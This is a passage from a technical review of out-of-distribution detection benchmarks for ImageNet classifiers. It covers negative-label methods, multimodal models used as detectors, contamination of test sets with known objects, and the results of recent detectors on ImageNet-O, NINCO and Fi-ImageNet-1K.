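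The conclusion holds better for some models than for others. Given the true names, SigLIP2-g, a large recent model, accepted only 6.0% of the unknown images, compared with 51.3% when given near siblings. The smallest model, CLIP-B/16, still accepted 33.6% with the true names, so its vectors must either lack some of the visual detail or match it poorly with the text.

The true names also have two advantages besides being correct. First, there are only 522 of them, so far fewer images of known classes match them than would match 19,600 siblings. Adding the true names to the longer list would show how much of the 45-point gap comes from the missing names and how much from the thousands of irrelevant ones. Second, the benchmark favours images that are easy to name, because annotators kept a photograph only if they could agree on a specific label, with a suggestion from GPT-5.4 to help them.

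Using the true names still gave an FPR95 of 19.0% on ImageNet-O. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, because some ImageNet-O images show known objects.

A real detector couldn't use the list of true names, because the list comes from the test labels. A developer who knew which unknown classes users would upload could add them to the classifier instead. Listing every name is also impractical, because longer lists cause more false alarms and no list can include a product that doesn't exist yet. The result for the true names is therefore a rough upper limit on what better lists could achieve with these models.

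Text labels also work only if the model can match them to what the images show. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on four common test sets. CLIP, using both known and outlier names, had an average FPR95 of 32.9%, against 52.6% for the best image-only method tested. But in *ICONIC-444* (2026), which tests detectors on a specialised collection of 3.1 million images, zero-shot CLIP labelled only 20.3% of the known images correctly, and CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones. If a model can't match the known names to the right images, adding other names is unlikely to help much.

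### Multimodal language models as detectors

A multimodal language model could do the whole task in one step. Given a photograph and the list of known classes, it can reply that nothing on the list fits. Rozumnyi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 this way while building their benchmark. They gave it all 1,000 ImageNet names and told it to answer "nothing from provided classnames" if the main subject wasn't among them or the model was unsure. The human annotators used these answers only as evidence, and the paper doesn't report how often the answers were right.

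Most tests of these models as image classifiers rule out such an answer. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) prompts GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to choose exactly one of the 1,000 names and to guess if uncertain. This instruction gives the models a limitation of ordinary classifiers that they don't otherwise have.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, also required an answer from the list, but their results give some idea of how a detector of this kind would behave. They tested five multimodal models on 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes, which human annotators had relabelled. The models sometimes gave a name that wasn't on the list. The researchers counted these answers as wrong in one version of the test and replaced each with the most similar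 name on the list in another.

| Model | Off-list answers count as wrong, accuracy (%) | Off-list answers replaced, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4 | 74.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8 | 62.8 |

EVA-02, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, reached 90.0%. Kisel and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

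Treating every off-list answer as a rejection would wrongly reject some photographs of known classes. When replacing an off-list answer with a similar name made it correct, the photograph did show a known class, and the model had only used the wrong words for it. This happened with about 10% of all the photographs for LLaVA-OneVision, so the detector would wrongly reject at least that many, twice the 5% that FPR95 allows. For GPT-4o the minimum is about 1%, but the true figure could be higher because the replacement doesn't always find the right name.

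The study doesn't measure how often the models would correctly reject an unknown class. The annotators found no known class in 1,345 of the photographs, and Kisel and colleagues counted every answer to those as correct. To measure rejection, they would have had to allow "none of these" as an answer and count how often each model gave it for these photographs and for the rest. Those counts would give only one pair of error rates per model. Comparing a model with other detectors by FPR95 requires a score for each photograph, such as the probability the model assigns to "none of these".

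### Whether such models still have unknown classes

Ming and colleagues keep the usual definition, under which a class is unknown if it is missing from the task's list, regardless of the model's training data. This avoids the problem that it may seem odd to call any class unknown to CLIP and multimodal language models, which were trained on a very wide range of images and text.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that definitions based on lists of classes don't work for these models. Their training data has no fixed set of categories, and outsiders usually can't inspect it to verify that a class is new to the model. They instead look for objects that a model probably learned poorly because the objects are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form. They used models that compare images with text to find difficult cases, and built a test of about 40,000 yes-or-no items.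 Ten multimodal models did markedly worse on these than on ordinary images, even though the objects belonged to common categories. The test measures something closer to covariate shift than to the detection of unknown classes.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define unknown concepts separately for each model. A concept counts as recognised in an image if the image's similarity to the concept's name exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using 2,000 background images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of pets, so that only about 5% of these exceed it for any of the concepts. They test 37 CLIP-type models on 560 concepts, including recent things, fictional things and fine textures.

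The best model recognised the concept in 79.8% of the 30,752 images and in 59.6% of a harder subset. On the harder subset, the average fell from 48.4% for models released in 2022 to 41.1% for those from 2023, then rose to 52.4% for those from 2025. Fictional and synthetic concepts were the easiest, at 68.9% on average, and fine-grained details and textures were the hardest, at 24.6%.

Results on the harder subset have the same weakness as results on ImageNet-O. Luo and colleagues selected its images because an early CLIP model gave them low similarity scores with their assigned names. That model's recognition rate fell from 60.5% on the full set to 15.0% on the subset, a much larger drop than the best model's. Luo and colleagues also left web-search errors in the collection, and selecting for low similarity tends to keep images with the wrong name. Some of the results counted as failures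 may therefore be correct, because the assigned name doesn't describe the image.

Even so, the full set suggests that some concepts remain unfamiliar to all of these models, or at least hard to match with their names. A good model can name a T. rex, so the detector only needs the right word on its list of negative labels. But if the model can't match a concept with its name, adding that name to the list won't help.

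## Known objects in test sets meant to contain only unknown ones

Some images in ImageNet-O show a known object, so a detector should accept them. This fault, called in-distribution (ID) contamination, affects most of the test sets researchers use with ImageNet-1K classifiers, and several of them much more than ImageNet-O.

### How common known objects are

Bitterwolf and colleagues examined 400 random images from each of the common test sets. They searched every image, including its background, for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They excluded unclear images from the calculation; these made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

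| Test set | Contents | Images with a known object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5 |
| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the known ones in WordNet | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones in WordNet | 41.6 |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K, filtered by class | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1 |
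| 360OpenSet | classes dropped from ImageNet's yearly competition after 2010 | 26.9 |
| Textures | close-ups of patterns | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K, filtered by confidence | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 |

SSB (the Semantic Shift Benchmark) is Vaze and colleagues' pair of easy and hard sets, and COOD comes from Galil and colleagues. With samples of 400, chance can move a share by up to five percentage points in either direction. The order of sets with similar shares is uncertain, but the gap between Places and OpenImage-O is too large to be due to chance.

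ImageNet-O has the lowest share of images containing known objects among the five test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, at about one in five. Keeping only images that a classifier labeled confidently should have raised this share, but graduate students then selected images by hand and probably removed enough contaminated ones to more than offset the increase.

The audit covered all 1,000 known classes, but the original ImageNet-O test treats only 200 of them as known. A photograph of an object from the other 800 is contaminated for an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier but not for the original test. Contamination in the original test must therefore be lower than 20.2%, unless every known object belonged to one of the 200 classes.

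### Known classes under other names

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is categorical contamination, in which a class in the test set is a known class under another name or a narrower version of one. ImageNet-O has photographs of analytical balances and pickles, although "scale" and "cucumber" are known classes. Places has hayfields and cornfields, although "hay" and "corn" are known. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong to the known class "mushroom".

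Incidental contamination occurs when an image of an unknown class also shows a known object. For example, a photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and a photograph of the sky may include an aeroplane. Images in the "striped" category of Textures often show zebras.

Textures gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. Wang and colleagues had already removed four of its 47 categories (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) because they matched the known classes bubble, honeycomb, spider web and spiral. This only lowered the share of images containing known objects from 25.6% to 20.0%.

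Much of the categorical contamination comes from the structure of WordNet. No ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another, but the rest of ImageNet-21K includes both ancestors and descendants of the known classes. Deleting only the 1,000 known classes from ImageNet-21K leaves in classes such as "rainbow lorikeet", "king vulture" and "bobwhite quail", even though "lorikeet", "vulture" and "quail" are known.

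A program could follow WordNet's links and delete every ancestor and descendant as well. This would remove the lorikeets but miss overlaps that the hierarchy doesn't record. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any breed in WordNet, yet its photographs mostly show German shepherds, a known class. "Alley cat" similarly overlaps with the known classes of cat. An organ pipe is part of an organ rather than a kind of organ, so the program wouldn't delete it either.

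Checking class names cannot reveal a plate next to a table knife. A program that examined the images could, but doing so reliably on difficult photographs would require solving the problem the test is meant to measure. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and challenging test set requires inspecting the images by hand.

### Why contamination counts against better classifiers

One photograph from the audit shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, which is a known class, with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image. The test counts this as an error. A ResNet-50, a weaker network, did not assign high confidence to any class, so the detector rejected the image and the test counts that as a success.

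The other photograph shows a flying fox (a large bat), which belongs to an unknown class, with oranges in the background. The transformer labelled the photograph "orange", which correctly describes part of it, but the test penalises this answer. ResNet-50 wrongly labelled it "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the 38% threshold, so the test credits it with a rejection.

The size of the effect depends on three numbers. Let c be the share of test images with a known object, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and u the share of truly unknown images that it accepts. The reported error rate is

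$$\text{FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,u$$

Suppose c is 20%. A strong detector accepts 90% of the images with known objects and 20% of the truly unknown ones, so its reported FPR95 is 34%. A weak detector accepts 40% of the first group and 30% of the second, so its reported FPR95 is 32%. The weak detector appears slightly better, although it accepts 1.5 times as many of the truly unknown images.

Removing the contaminated images lowers FPR95 by c(a − u), so the reduction is largest for detectors that distinguish known objects from unknown ones well. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured this with a vision transformer. On Species, cleaning reduced the FPR95 of the MSP by 25.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis distance by 33.2 points. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning therefore increased the difference between the two scores by about seven points on each dataset. For one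 strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the images counted as errors contained known objects.

### ImageNet-O before and after cleaning

A detector that rejected every truly unknown image in ImageNet-O and accepted 95% of the contaminated ones would have an FPR95 of 0.95 × 20.2%, or about 19%. In 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reported a lower FPR95 of 18.0% for EVA-02, a large vision transformer, combined with Mahalanobis++.

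This doesn't mean that the detector is better than perfect. Bitterwolf and colleagues had published the images left after cleaning their samples, 309 of them from ImageNet-O, and on these the same detector accepted 12.3%. The formula then gives the share of contaminated images that it accepted:

$$a = \frac{18.0 - 0.798 \times 12.3}{0.202} \approx 41\%$$

The estimate of 19% wrongly assumes that detectors accept known objects in the background as often as known objects that are the subject of the photograph. The threshold comes from ImageNet's validation images, in which a known object is usually prominent, so a small pole beside a road may not score high enough to be accepted.

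Both inputs to the calculation have sampling errors. For a share p measured on n random images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 12.3% measured on 309 images has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true figure for the clean part of ImageNet-O probably lies between 9% and 16%. The share of contaminated images also has an error of about two points. Given these errors, the detector may have accepted about 25% to 55% of the contaminated images, but not 95%. The improvement from 18.0% to 12.3% after cleaning is unlikely to be luck. If cleaning made no difference, a random set of 309 images would give a result this far from 18.0% less than once in a hundred attempts.

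The other test sets show the same pattern. The table compares EVA-02's best FPR95 results with the FPR95 that a detector would have if it rejected every unknown image and accepted 95% of the contaminated ones.

| Test set | Only contaminated images accepted, at 95% (%) | Best result, full set (%) | Best result, cleaned sample (%) | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 56.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 153 |
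| Species | 54.2 | 40.2 | 15.1 | 172 |
| SSB-easy | 50.7 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 151 |
| SSB-hard | 39.5 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 208 |
| COOD | 36.3 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 212 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 30.5 | 48.2 | 35.7 | 235 |
| 360OpenSet | 25.6 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 236 |
| Textures | 24.3 | 21.2 | 9.7 | 288 |
| ImageNet-O | 19.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 309 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 368 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 383 |

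On nine of the eleven sets, the best detector accepted fewer images than expected from the first column. On COOD, about 38% of the images show a known object, but the detector accepted only 13.8% of all the images. It therefore rejected more than 60% of the images that show a known object, even if every image it accepted shows one.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) provide a likely reason in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They drew boxes around the known objects in ImageNet's validation images and compared them with the labels that classifiers chose. In photographs with several known classes, EVA-02's top label matched the largest object 59% of the time, the second largest 33% and the fourth largest 14%. These figures concern labels rather than detection scores, but they suggest that small objects influence the network's output much less than large ones.

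Cleaning also changes which test sets look difficult. On the full sets, SSB-easy and SSB-hard seem about equally hard, with results of 30.0% and 33.1%, but on the cleaned samples the results are 7.3% and 24.0%. SSB-easy looked harder than it is because more than half of its images show known objects.

On average, cleaning reduced FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned figures make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Rozumnyi and colleagues selected the best of 21 detectors separately for every set, and luck plays a larger part in that selection with 150 images than with 50,000. For ImageNet-O, the same detector was best before and after cleaning.

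Contamination matters much less for weaker detectors. ViM with BiT, for example, accepted 61.5% of ImageNet-O. Even if it accepted every contaminated image, those images account for only about 20 of the 61.5 points, so it must also have accepted about half of the truly unknown images. Most of the early failures on ImageNet-O were real errors. Contamination became a serious problem only once detectors had improved enough that contaminated images made up a large part of their remaining errors.

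### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid both kinds of contamination. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected each image themselves instead of hiring online workers or students. They worked in four steps:

1. Choose a candidate class from an existing collection or from a website.
2. Read WordNet's definitions, the species records on iNaturalist and Wikipedia to decide whether any known class covers it.
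3. Look at every image of the class, and discard it if any part of a known object is visible or if there is any doubt.
4. Discard images in which the unknown object itself is missing, such as photographs of an animal's tracks or remains.

During the third step, they displayed, as a reminder, the five known labels to which a vision transformer gave the highest probabilities for the image. If a small object's label was not among the five and the inspector missed the object, the image would have stayed in the set, so a few contaminated images may remain.

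Of the 64 classes, 35 come from Species, seven from Food-101, four from a collection of photographs taken in nursing homes, four from Caltech-101, three from Places and one, "bagpipe", from ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues collected the other ten from iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites. Species and Places were the two most contaminated sets in the audit, so even a contaminated source can yield clean test images if someone checks them.

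Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for varied and difficult classes for NINCO. They argue that random sampling was impossible because there is no list of everything a classifier might encounter. An average over NINCO therefore describes performance on these 64 classes, more than half of which are species, and doesn't estimate how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use.

Results for a single class are less precise than the average across classes. Most classes have about 100 images, which gives a standard error of up to five points. The smallest class, a clam, has 31 images, and its standard error can reach nine points. A small difference between two detectors on one class is therefore weak evidence that one is better, though a consistent improvement across most classes is good evidence.

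### Unknown objects among ImageNet's own test images

FPR95 also depends on the images of known classes, because they set the threshold. These images usually come from ImageNet-1K's validation set, and some show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images and named the result ReImageNet. Their seven annotators were not subject experts, but they trained for the task and worked through related classes in groups, usually of about seven. For each image, they could consult a model's suggestions and example photographs of the suggested classes. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images show more than one known class, and 3.8% show none.

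The wrong labels matter little for detection. A photograph labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge still shows a known class, so the detector should accept it. The 3.8% matter more because they show no class on the list. For example, one photograph that ImageNet's makers labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that is not on the list.

Volkov and colleagues count 1,886 of these images. Suppose a detector correctly gave them its lowest scores. The usual threshold rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of the 50,000 images, or 2,500. It would reject all 1,886 unknown ones and only 614 of the other 48,114, so the detector would accept 98.7% of the truly known images instead of 95%. This requires a lower threshold, which also accepts more images of unknown classes, so scoring the 1,886 images correctly could worsen the detector's FPR95.

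The effect is still small for existing detectors, which accept most of these images. The exact number of truly unknown images is also hard to determine. Volkov and colleagues told annotators to choose "not sure" over "none of ImageNet classes" if they had any doubt about an object. Rozumnyi and colleagues later rechecked 2,597 images to which ReImageNet had assigned no class. This is more than 1,886, possibly because the annotations were still being revised.

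| Mark in ReImageNet | Images | Unknown class confirmed | Known object found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The second team found a known object even in 42% of the images firmly marked "none". The 655 confirmed images, which became the test set Fi-ImageNet-1K, are 1.3% of the validation set. If all the undecided images also showed unknown classes, the share would be 3.3%. For their experiments, Rozumnyi and colleagues removed both groups from the known images before setting the threshold.

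Volkov and colleagues also looked for label errors in ImageNet-A, the companion set to ImageNet-O. They selected the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agreed. The models' shared label was wrong 2.6% of the time on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, according to ReImageNet, but it differed from the official label 14.8% of the time on ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues estimate from this difference that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong.

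The rise was larger for ImageNet-A than for any of the other five test sets. One would expect this if selecting images that fool a classifier also selects images with wrong labels. The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ordinary photographs. But they may share some of the mistakes that the set was designed to provoke.

### What counts as a known object

The two groups' counts differ partly because they used different rules. Bitterwolf and colleagues exclude a picture from the unknown images if any part of a known object is visible in it, and Rozumnyi and colleagues do the same. Volkov and colleagues first tried to label every visible object, but their annotators kept finding things only a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the context. The labels then depended on how hard each person had looked, so the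 final rule counts an object only if a person notices it immediately.

Clothing makes the strict rule hard to apply. "T-shirt" and "sock" are both known classes, and in one photograph of a fountain the annotators labelled a tiny example of each. Under the strict rule, a picture of an unknown musical instrument is contaminated if the person playing it is wearing socks. A test set built this way will probably contain few photographs with people in them, although users upload many such photographs. But a detector should clearly reject the images that remain.

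Another possible rule is to consider only the main subject, which fits how people usually use a classifier. Someone who photographs a flying fox wants to know what the animal is, and "orange" is a useless answer even if there are oranges behind it. But choosing the main subject also takes judgment. Volkov and colleagues asked their annotators to mark objects that stand out at once, and found that size was a poor guide. In one photograph a small hockey puck stood out, while in another a doormat that filled most of the picture did not. ImageNet's original labels aren't a reliable guide either, since they usually reflect the search term used to find the picture rather than its most prominent object.

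The choice of rule changes what a test measures. Under the strict rule, accepting the flying fox and the oranges was correct. If only the main subject counts, the transformer made a mistake by accepting them, and the penalty was justified. The incidental cases in the audit are therefore contamination only under the definition that Bitterwolf and colleagues adopted. An analytical balance is contamination under any of these rules, because it is a scale.

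It can also be unclear whether a species closely related to a known class counts as unknown, because ImageNet classes often have several names that don't always mean the same thing. One class has the names "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "*Pongo pygmaeus*". The scientific name refers only to the Bornean orangutan, but the common name also includes the Sumatran orangutan. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an animal as unknown only if it fits none of the names, so they exclude Sumatran orangutans from the unknown classes. They accept the northern elephant seal as unknown. It resembles a sea lion, which is a known class, but it has no external ears and no definition of "sea lion" includes it.

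This rule relies on class names, but a classifier learns from photographs, which don't always match those names. According to Volkov and colleagues, the class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, tigers and oncillas, which are small wild cats from South America. A network trained on photographs of oncillas with that label can reasonably apply it to another oncilla, regardless of the dictionary definition. Volkov and colleagues rewrote many definitions to match the validation images. They did not check the training images, and they warn that the two sets differ.

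Some photographs may not show enough to identify the object. The Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, both known classes, evolved separately to look almost identical. The annotators changed one photograph's label from horned viper to sidewinder only after an image search traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If one of the two snakes were not a known class, a test could correctly label all its photographs as unknown, and a detector that had only the pixels might still be unable to tell them from photographs of the other snake.

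## How well detectors do now on unknown classes that resemble known ones

The best recent classifiers reject more than 80% of ImageNet-O images at the usual threshold. They do much worse on a newer test set of photographs that people had mistaken for known classes.

### ImageNet-O in 2026

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc scores. The table gives each classifier's best results on ImageNet-O.

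| Classifier | Training besides ImageNet-1K | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 38.4 | 91.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 32.8 | 93.2 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 31.9 | 93.6 |
| DINOv2-g | unlabelled images | 30.6 | 93.4 |
| DINOv3-7B | unlabelled images | 30.6 | 92.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K | 22.7 | 94.7 |
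| EVA-02-L | self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K | 18.0 | 95.8 |

Five of these classifiers had trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-O photographs and their labels. That probably helped them, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the two DINO networks learned their features without labels and did about as well as the ViT. The DINO networks are much larger, though, with 1.1 and 6.7 billion parameters against the ViT's 87 million, and they may have seen some of the photographs without labels.

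These figures are not comparable with the AUPR results from 2021. The 2026 test had 48,365 known images, so the chance level for AUPR would be about 4% instead of 16.67%. The earlier test also used only 200 of the 1,000 labels, which changes the model's confidence on every image.

Wang and colleagues' 2022 tests are a better comparison because they used all 1,000 labels and reported FPR95. In those tests, ViM accepted 74.8% of ImageNet-O images with a version of ResNet-50 and 36.8% with a ViT. The best results for similar networks in 2026 were 69.2% and 31.9%. The networks aren't identical, but newer scoring methods seem to have improved results by only about five points, while EVA-02 is 51 points better than ResNet-50.

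The 2026 results also somewhat overstate how well detectors would do in practice, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 scores for each classifier after seeing the test results, whereas a developer has to choose a score in advance. The paper gives results for every score only on its own test set, Fi-ImageNet-1K. On that set, the best score for each classifier gave an average FPR95 of 69.7%. A developer who had chosen relative Mahalanobis++ for all eight classifiers would have done almost as well, at 70.3%, but one who had chosen the MSP would have got 78.4%.

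### Near and far test sets

For ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 puts SSB-hard and NINCO in its near group and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in its far group. Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, because the 1,000 classes are too varied for a clear boundary between near and far in meaning. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' AUROC results for a ResNet-50.

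| Score | Near (%) | Far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH removed 71% of the gap between the MSP's AUROC and a perfect one on the far sets, but only 9% on the near sets. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score did better than the MSP on far images but worse on near ones, so results on far images can be a poor guide to results on near ones.

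Sorting the test sets by difficulty explains part of this contrast. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near images was also slow because most researchers had designed and tested their methods on far ones.

ID contamination also lowers the near results. In the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, 41.6% of SSB-hard images showed an object from a known class. A detector that scored those images like ordinary known ones and separated all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of 79% on SSB-hard. If it also had a perfect result on NINCO, its average for the near group would be 90%. ASH averages 78.2%, well below that.

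Changing the training images helped more on the near sets than changing the score. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training photograph, raised near AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH, the best result in the comparison, and by 1.5 points for MSP. Other kinds of augmentation were less reliable. RegMixup, which blends different photographs, raised ASH's near AUROC by 0.3 points with 1,000 known classes and lowered it by 3.0 points with 200.

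Post-hoc scores for ResNet-50 have improved little since ASH appeared in 2023. Park and colleagues tested their 2026 score, FOLD, on the same five sets. FOLD's best version, which includes ASH, had an average AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 88.7% for ASH alone. Both had an FPR95 of 37.0%.

### NINCO class by class

The best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' 2023 comparison was a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, using the Mahalanobis distance. Its mean FPR95 over NINCO's 64 unknown classes was 27.5%, but it accepted most images from several of those classes as known.

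| Unknown class | Known class it resembles | Images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98 |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91 |
| Donut | bagel | 84 |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69 |

The other 59 classes averaged about 23%. The detector is therefore much less reliable on a photograph of a donut than it is on average.

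As Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, many people would also struggle with the seals and the spiders. The three foods, though, are easier for people to tell from their lookalikes. A ConvNeXt with the same score rarely did better where the ViT did badly, and it missed some classes that the ViT detected well, such as the long-tailed silverfish. Using both networks together would probably not help much with the hardest classes.

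A better mean does not always indicate progress on hard classes. With the same ViT, MaxLogit had a mean FPR95 of 37.8%, compared with 51.9% for the MSP, but most of that gain came from classes that were already fairly easy. MaxLogit and the MSP performed about equally on the hardest classes. The Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM did better than the MSP on both easy and hard classes.

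By 2026, EVA-02 with Mahalanobis++ accepted 16.9% of NINCO's images. This is a share of all images rather than a mean over classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not report which classes account for the remaining errors.

### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO's photographs come from many different sources, so a detector might reject some of them for their style. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to measure semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, all taken from ImageNet-21K. They narrowed down the classes in four steps:

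1. Delete the 1,000 known classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet.
2. Delete every class below "organism", because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories of living things. Pictures of the class "herbivore" show cattle, for example, but WordNet doesn't link the two.
3. Widen each known class to the broadest category that still separates it from the other known classes, and delete everything in that category. If the known classes were dogs and vehicles, "dog" would widen to "animal", and cats would be deleted.
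4. Choose the final classes by hand, leaving out any that people could not reliably distinguish from a known class. A viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a known class.

The last step took 20 hours, and a further six hours went into removing mislabelled images.

The second and third steps make the test cleaner but remove most close relatives of known classes. ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants. Its images are near-distribution mainly because the same people collected them and the images of known classes in the same way.

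Yang and colleagues found that newer scores gained very little over the MSP on this test. They explain that these scores had done better on earlier benchmarks because they tend to give higher ranks than the MSP does to known images that the classifier mislabels. This raises AUROC even if the unknown images score no lower. It helps if the aim is to find new classes, since the mislabelled images still belong to known ones, but not if the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes, because the detector then accepts more of them.

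Yang and colleagues also applied the scores to networks with random, untrained weights. These networks have learned nothing about any class, so a score that measures unfamiliar classes should detect nothing. The scores still responded strongly to covariate shift, so some of their success on images in a different style may have little to do with what the classifier has learned.

How much other scores improve on the MSP depends on the network. On NINCO, using the Mahalanobis distance instead of the MSP nearly halved the mean FPR95 with the pretrained ViT. With a ResNet-50, the best score lowered it only from 72.4% to 62.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance raised it.

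ImageNet-OOD also provides a check on ImageNet-O, because both sets come from ImageNet-21K but only ImageNet-O consists of images that fooled a ResNet-50. In the 2026 tests, ResNet-50's best AUROC was 85.6% on ImageNet-OOD and 79.5% on ImageNet-O. The other seven classifiers did about equally well on both sets or better on ImageNet-O. This suggests that selecting images that fooled a ResNet-50 puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage even with scores other than the MSP. ResNet-50 was also the only one of the eight without extra training data, which may explain part of the difference.

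### Mislabelled photographs in ImageNet's own validation set

Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked ReImageNet's annotations and confirmed that 655 validation photographs show unknown classes, although ImageNet's makers had given each one a known label. These photographs make up Fi-ImageNet-1K, published in September 2026.

For each image, the annotators had five kinds of evidence: a description by GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. Two annotators first judged each image independently. They could call it unknown only if they could name a specific class outside the known classes and saw no known object anywhere in it. Their verdict was final if they agreed. Otherwise, a third annotator joined them, and the image was left out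 unless all three agreed.

The 655 images show 522 different classes, and 58% of them are of animals. The annotators marked 358 as closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel", a concert tuba labelled "French horn" and a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The other 297 have a looser resemblance, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

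The table gives each classifier's best FPR95 on three test sets, and its best AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

| Classifier | NINCO, FPR95 (%) | ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 (%) | Fi-ImageNet-1K, FPR95 (%) | Fi-ImageNet-1K, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 32.0 | 36.5 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3 | 35.5 | 69.2 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | 24.2 | 33.5 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
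| DINOv2-g | 29.3 | 40.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0 | 25.7 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| EVA-02-L | 16.9 | 18.8 | 65.0 | 84.2 |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1 | 38.4 | 64.4 | 81.0 |

Every combination of classifier and score accepted at least 64.4% of the images. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 22 more classifiers, and none did better.

Better networks help much less on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on the other sets. EVA-02's FPR95 is 42 points lower than ResNet-50's on NINCO and 45 points lower on ImageNet-OOD, but only 15 points lower on Fi-ImageNet-1K. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also helps less. Both this paper and Bitterwolf and colleagues' compare seven pairs of networks with and without it. On average, pretraining lowered the best FPR95 by 17 points on NINCO and by 4.7 points on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

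With 655 images, an FPR95 near 65% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the order of the top few classifiers is uncertain. The difference between this test and the others is too large to be sampling error, since EVA-02's next-worst result was 48.2%, on ImageNet-1K-OOD.

Fi-ImageNet-1K is the hardest of these sets by FPR95, but ImageNet-1K-OOD is harder by AUROC, with EVA-02 getting 83.3% on it and 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The two measures can disagree because most Fi-ImageNet-1K images score above the usual threshold but below a typical known image.

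### Why these photographs are so hard to detect

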